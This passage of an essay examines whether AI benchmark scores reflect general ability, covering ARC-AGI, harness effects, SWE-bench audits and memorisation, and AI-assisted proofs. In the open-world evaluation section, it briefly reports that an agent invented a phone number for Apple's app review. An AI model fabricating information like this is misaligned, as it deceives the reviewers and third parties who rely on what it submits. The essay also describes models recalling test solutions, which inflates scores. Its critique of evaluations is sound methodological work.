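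OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), called this a "surprising and important" advance and noted that GPT-4o had scored only 5% earlier that year. But ARC Prize later reported that, according to OpenAI, the training data for this version of o3 had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

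ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the first test. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks and that four teams scored above 85%.

ARC Prize suspects that leading models owe part of their scores on both tests to training on similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. The scored tasks are private, but a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model trained this way has little left to work out during the test. ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt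 contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, such as green for 3. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

Systems trained on less data give some idea of how much data matters. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, that scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the benchmark remains unsaturated as a test of data efficiency if one excludes large language models and systems trained on vast numbers of invented puzzles. Data efficiency is close to what Chollet originally asked about, and ordinary leaderboard scores don't measure it.

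### ARC-AGI-3 and action efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must discover the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models over the internet, and the other half are for the contest.

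The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs to complete a level on its first encounter with a game. For a completed level it is roughly

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{system's moves}}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. If the human figure is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned earlier. Reasoning between moves is free. Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, when he proposed scoring a test-taker by how much feedback it needed before it could reliably solve a task.

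The human figure comes from ten members of the public per game, none of whom had seen the game before. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among those who completed it. It describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each game, but a typical person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

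At release, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. The models were failing to complete most levels, not just wasting moves, since a model that finished every level with five times the human number of moves would still score 4%.

### How the harness changes the score

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model can remember, see and do. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, the company looked for the cause and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well.

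OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning from earlier moves and one, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize has since found a similar effect in its own tests on the semi-private games. In the table, the standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward, while the provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal.

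| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. Such a harness can contain its designers' strategies, so the score can partly reflect the designers' intelligence. A research team at Duke University built one while working with a few public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

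Memory seems different, because retaining one's own reasoning gives no hint about the rules of a game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of what the whole system can learn, although the standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. However, part of the rise from 0.50% to 99.9% came from the change of harness rather than from improvement in the models.

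### The results by the standards of 2019

ARC Prize defined beating ARC-AGI-3 in advance as matching or exceeding human action efficiency across private games that the system is seeing for the first time. With the adapter, the best models have done this on the semi-private set. By Chollet's argument, this result deserves more weight than a win at chess because the models had to learn unfamiliar games. Brute force is an unlikely explanation, since the score penalises wasted moves. Saturating this benchmark is real evidence that current systems can learn new tasks of this kind quickly.

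The evidence is weaker for intelligence as Chollet defined it. Action efficiency counts moves during the test, which correspond roughly to experience in his formula. A model's earlier training determines its starting state, so it belongs under priors, and the score does not include it. Two models that each finish a game in 40 moves get the same score, even if one has already trained on a million similar games. The formula would place that model near the bottom row of the earlier table. In his 2019 paper, Chollet insisted on controlling for both priors and experience, and advised against using such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes.

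To limit the problem, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and it tries to discount gains that come from targeting the test. *ARC-AGI-3* lists training on invented lookalike games as a form of overfitting. Organisers can refuse a specialised harness, but they can't easily inspect a company's training data. The human testers had prior experience too, and some had presumably played video games for years, but no person has had anything like a large model's training.

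The score also leaves out money. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received $115–$140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or around $20 per game. ARC Prize chose to use the number of moves to represent every kind of efficiency, and a measure that included money would still favour people.

The uncontrolled training is a serious problem for a claim about intelligence in Chollet's sense. It matters less for a claim about general competence, because a system with enormous priors could do well across a wide range of tasks even though the formula gave it a low score. Chollet's best reply is that the world keeps producing situations that no developer prepared for. The ARC Prize paper similarly says that the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work only where they had enough knowledge of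 the field and exact feedback on their answers. If so, they would not be competent at work they had not been prepared for. ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to expose that limit, but six months later the best models had largely passed it.

### Aptitude for one kind of puzzle

Learning small grid games quickly might itself be a specialised skill. In 2019 Chollet admitted he hadn't shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He expected a system with human-level scores to be able to learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, and he noted in support that similar intelligence tests predict success in people. But his own argument about chess implies that a test can be a good sign of general ability in people and a poor one in machines. He called his expectations "highly speculative" and said they might prove wrong, as Newell's had.

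The objection to GLUE's undefined population also applies to ARC. Chollet says the set of possible ARC tasks is purposely not formally definable, so nobody can treat the test's tasks as a random sample from it.

ARC Prize has a sensible safeguard against one trick solving all its games. Its designers check whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, and if so, they regard the games as too similar. This check shows only that the games differ from one another, and they could all still be unlike most of the tasks people care about.

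ARC Prize also cites its track record. Models that improved only through larger training runs did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and scores rose sharply when reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models then proved useful for programming. The timing suggests that the test measured something important, but this is only one case, and ARC Prize suspects that later scores on its first two tests reflect training on similar puzzles.

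The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. It says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and human abilities, so each version has to change as systems improve. The foundation is open about this approach, which is reasonable but has the drawback that Bowman and Dahl saw in tests made from a model's failures. Low initial scores partly reflect the search for weaknesses, and they are weak evidence of how far current systems are from general competence.

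## Whether high scores carry over to other tasks: the case for benchmarks and the evidence

A benchmark can be evidence of general competence without measuring intelligence in Chollet's sense, as long as its scores predict how well a system will do on other tasks. Defenders of benchmarks have good reasons to think that many benchmarks meet this condition.

Models tend to keep their ranking when researchers test them on new items. Models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on quite different ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A value of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. This somewhat weakens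 Raji and colleagues' complaint about arbitrary tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. Epoch AI uses the statistical model of Ho and colleagues to combine 41 benchmarks into one number. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark separates the two. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a related analysis, which found the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, whether the benchmark tested science or programming, as one would expect if a single broad ability lay behind the scores.

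The best systems also succeed at work that no benchmark contains. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No proof was known before then, so the training data could not have contained one.

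Evidence also comes from more ordinary work. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that developers merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made these time estimates, and the figures don't separate the AI's contribution from the developer's.

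### New items of the same kind

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and a gain on the old set usually went with a slightly larger gain on the new one. Years of competition on the old set had therefore produced real progress on similar photographs, although the old scores overstated how accurate the models would be on them.

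Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports that rankings of language models also change little when questions are reworded. A test with 264,761 paraphrased questions found values of Kendall's tau above 0.9. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. For ten models, which make 45 pairs, a value above 0.9 would mean that at most two pairs had swapped.

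Paul argues that a ranking needs only reliability, meaning consistent results, while a claim about ability also needs validity, meaning that the test measures that ability. Suppose three models score 95%, 90% and 85% on a benchmark, and 60%, 55% and 50% on new questions about the same subject. The ranking is the same, but the benchmark overstates each model's accuracy on the new questions by 35 percentage points. A ranking may also stay the same after questions are reworded only because every model uses a shortcut that still works.

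A ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are either, as *General capability* points out. For example, in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, ran eight models on two versions of its programming benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both, but its lead over Grok 4.7 was 7 points on the older version and 17 on the newer.

Stable rankings support a benchmark least when it is saturated, because the best systems then have nearly the same score. Paul found that two models with perfect scores differed about fortyfold in how sensitive they were to rewording.

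### Harder successors

Scores fall further when the structure of the questions changes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system is given the code and a description of a fault, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. In Paul's comparison, scores fell from 93.9% on this benchmark to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, though the ranking held. The fall from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 was far larger, but later models reversed it within months. Rankings don't always stay the same after such a change. Between Cognition's two versions, the model SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth, and 4 of the 28 pairs of models swapped order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71.

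A lower score on a harder test is weak evidence against a high score on an easier one. A student who gets 94% in arithmetic and 78% in algebra may know arithmetic well. But the drop from 93.9% to 77.8% does count against treating the higher score as near-mastery of software engineering.

Scores on the successor then rose as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These gains weaken any claim that progress on the older benchmark was a dead end. But they came from later models, so they don't show that the models at the top of the older benchmark already had the ability that the successor tests.

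How much the gains mean also depends on the quality of the successor, SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In the human part of the audit, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken. For 9.4%, the main fault was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions through. The others mostly had tests or prompts that would make a correct solution fail. By those figures, a system that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests, but no others, would score about 75%. The best score is 5 points higher, so that model must have passed some tasks by guessing or remembering requirements that the prompt left out or misstated. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation after this audit.

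### One broad ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI is unsure what the common factor in benchmark scores means, and describes two possibilities that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all.

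In the deep world, high scores predict success even at tasks that nobody prepared the system for, whereas in the contingent world they predict it only where some developer has put in the work. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent view in a second, much smaller component of the scores. Models that rate high on it do well at agentic tasks and less well at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, but the component is only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained for, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

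Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the common factor may simply reflect model size rather than a general ability, since larger models do better at almost everything. In a group of children of mixed ages, the older ones would likewise read better and run faster, though no single ability would explain both.

Standard factor models ignore the size of the AI models being tested. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several abilities, which produce the scores, with some measurement error. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Kearns's model described the data better than an ordinary factor model after adjusting for the complexity of each, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws,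 the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

This is a good reason not to call the common factor an ability, but scores can still predict other scores. If a model does well because it is large, and large models do well at most things, its score helps predict how it will do on other tasks. The prediction fails when a developer has reached the same score with a small model and a lot of focused training.

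Epoch AI acknowledges that correlations also tend to be higher between benchmarks that cover models from a wide range of release dates, because almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 therefore probably overstates how well one benchmark predicts which of two current models will do better on another.

The *ADELE technical blog* also argues that studies of this sort use too narrow a range of benchmarks, and that Epoch AI's mostly tested reasoning and mathematics. It says that explaining scores with only one to three abilities is inconsistent with the "jaggedness" of language models, which are strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. The criticism of the range is fair, but the claim of inconsistency goes too far, because a component that captures half the variation in scores leaves another half that can include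 this unevenness.

### Passing tests and producing usable work

Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether any of them predicts success at real work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this for SWE-bench Verified. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the automatic tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

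Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a 34% approval rate would become 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic grading. Some rejections were for style, and others were because the code broke something else or didn't fix the fault.

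METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The gap seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year, but this trend is very uncertain. When METR included only the models that were the best at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

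For current models, the nearest evidence is FrontierCode 2.0, in which maintainers write the criteria for whether a change is fit to merge. The best of Cognition's eight models scored 45.5% in October 2026, and a month later Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These tasks are larger and harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much the older benchmark exaggerated models' ability. But some of the difficulty comes from things the older benchmark rarely tested. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when a thorough developer would also fix the same bug in a neighbouring part.

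Benchmarks can also understate ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an agent may fail because of a small budget or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks. On these tasks, people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts then study the record of what it did.

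In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The record also showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. Writing the app cost $25 of the $1,000 total, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

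This method gives up much of what makes benchmarks useful, because other researchers can't repeat the run exactly and a handful of runs can't rank models. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that a single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen. The same limitation applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Aiming at the test

Goodhart's law is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a system's score is the sum of its ability at the task and a test-specific gain, such as points from practising on near copies of the items. Suppose also that the two are independent and normally distributed across systems. If a system scores $s$ points above average, its expected ability above average is

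$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_G^2} \times s$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_G$ are the standard deviations, or spreads, of ability and test-specific gain. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability. With spreads of 10 and 5 points it is 100/125, so a system 20 points above average is expected to be 16 points above average in ability. If developers start to aim at the test and the second spread rises to 10, the fraction falls to 100/200 and the same score implies an advantage of only 10 points.

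Even then, the score is still evidence of ability, but much weaker evidence. Comparisons between systems become less reliable when some developers aim at the test more than others. If practice added 15 points to every system's score, each score would be 15 points too high, but the ranking would still be accurate. The assumption of independence can also be wrong in either direction. Practice for a programming test may make a model better at programming generally, or it may use up effort that would have improved the model more elsewhere.

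SWE-bench Verified shows both flawed items and test-specific gain. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. (This differs from Cognition's unstated requirements, which a careful developer could work out from the code.)

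OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

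The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. That is about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500, so a system that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI gave up the benchmark was 80.9%, and the later 93.9% in Paul's comparison would require passing at least 51 of the faulty problems. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's developers wanted, but an obvious alternative is that they memorized the solutions, and we can't tell which from the score. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the items.

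Schmon concludes more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark's validity depends on the system taking it and on how developers optimised that system. Chollet made much the same point about chess skill in people and in programs. Researchers who validated a benchmark on earlier models would therefore need to validate it again on new ones.

On this view, saturation is evidence about whether the benchmark still measures what it used to, as well as a sign that people need a harder one. If scores rose sharply on one mathematics benchmark but stayed flat on all the others, the gain would probably be specific to that test. A rise on all of them would be more reassuring, provided developers hadn't targeted them all. Schmon suggests that papers introducing benchmarks should state such assumptions in a short report.

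### Famous problems as a benchmark

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the worst of these faults, since there is no answer to leak and the proof can be checked. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but object to companies using them as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then simplify until students could learn them.

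Proof served as a proxy for understanding because a person could hardly prove a great theorem without understanding much about it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes the worry that this proxy loses its value when machines can produce proofs without adding to human understanding. Sanderson wants universities to give academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural. This form of Goodhart's law doesn't require anyone to cheat. As in Schmon's argument, the same achievement supports a different conclusion when a different kind of solver produces it.

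Other mathematicians disagree about the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, replies that many mathematicians, himself included, aim to solve problems and see understanding as the means. He agrees that people learn from the attempt. As a boy, he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered some useful facts about sequences. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), argues that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed and that AI will change them again.

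This dispute is mainly about what people gain from a proof, and it does little to weaken the evidence of AI's competence. Solving a hard mathematical problem is a direct demonstration of the ability to solve such problems, not a proxy for it. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone because, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. It is even weaker evidence about work such as running a shop, where no computer can check each step.
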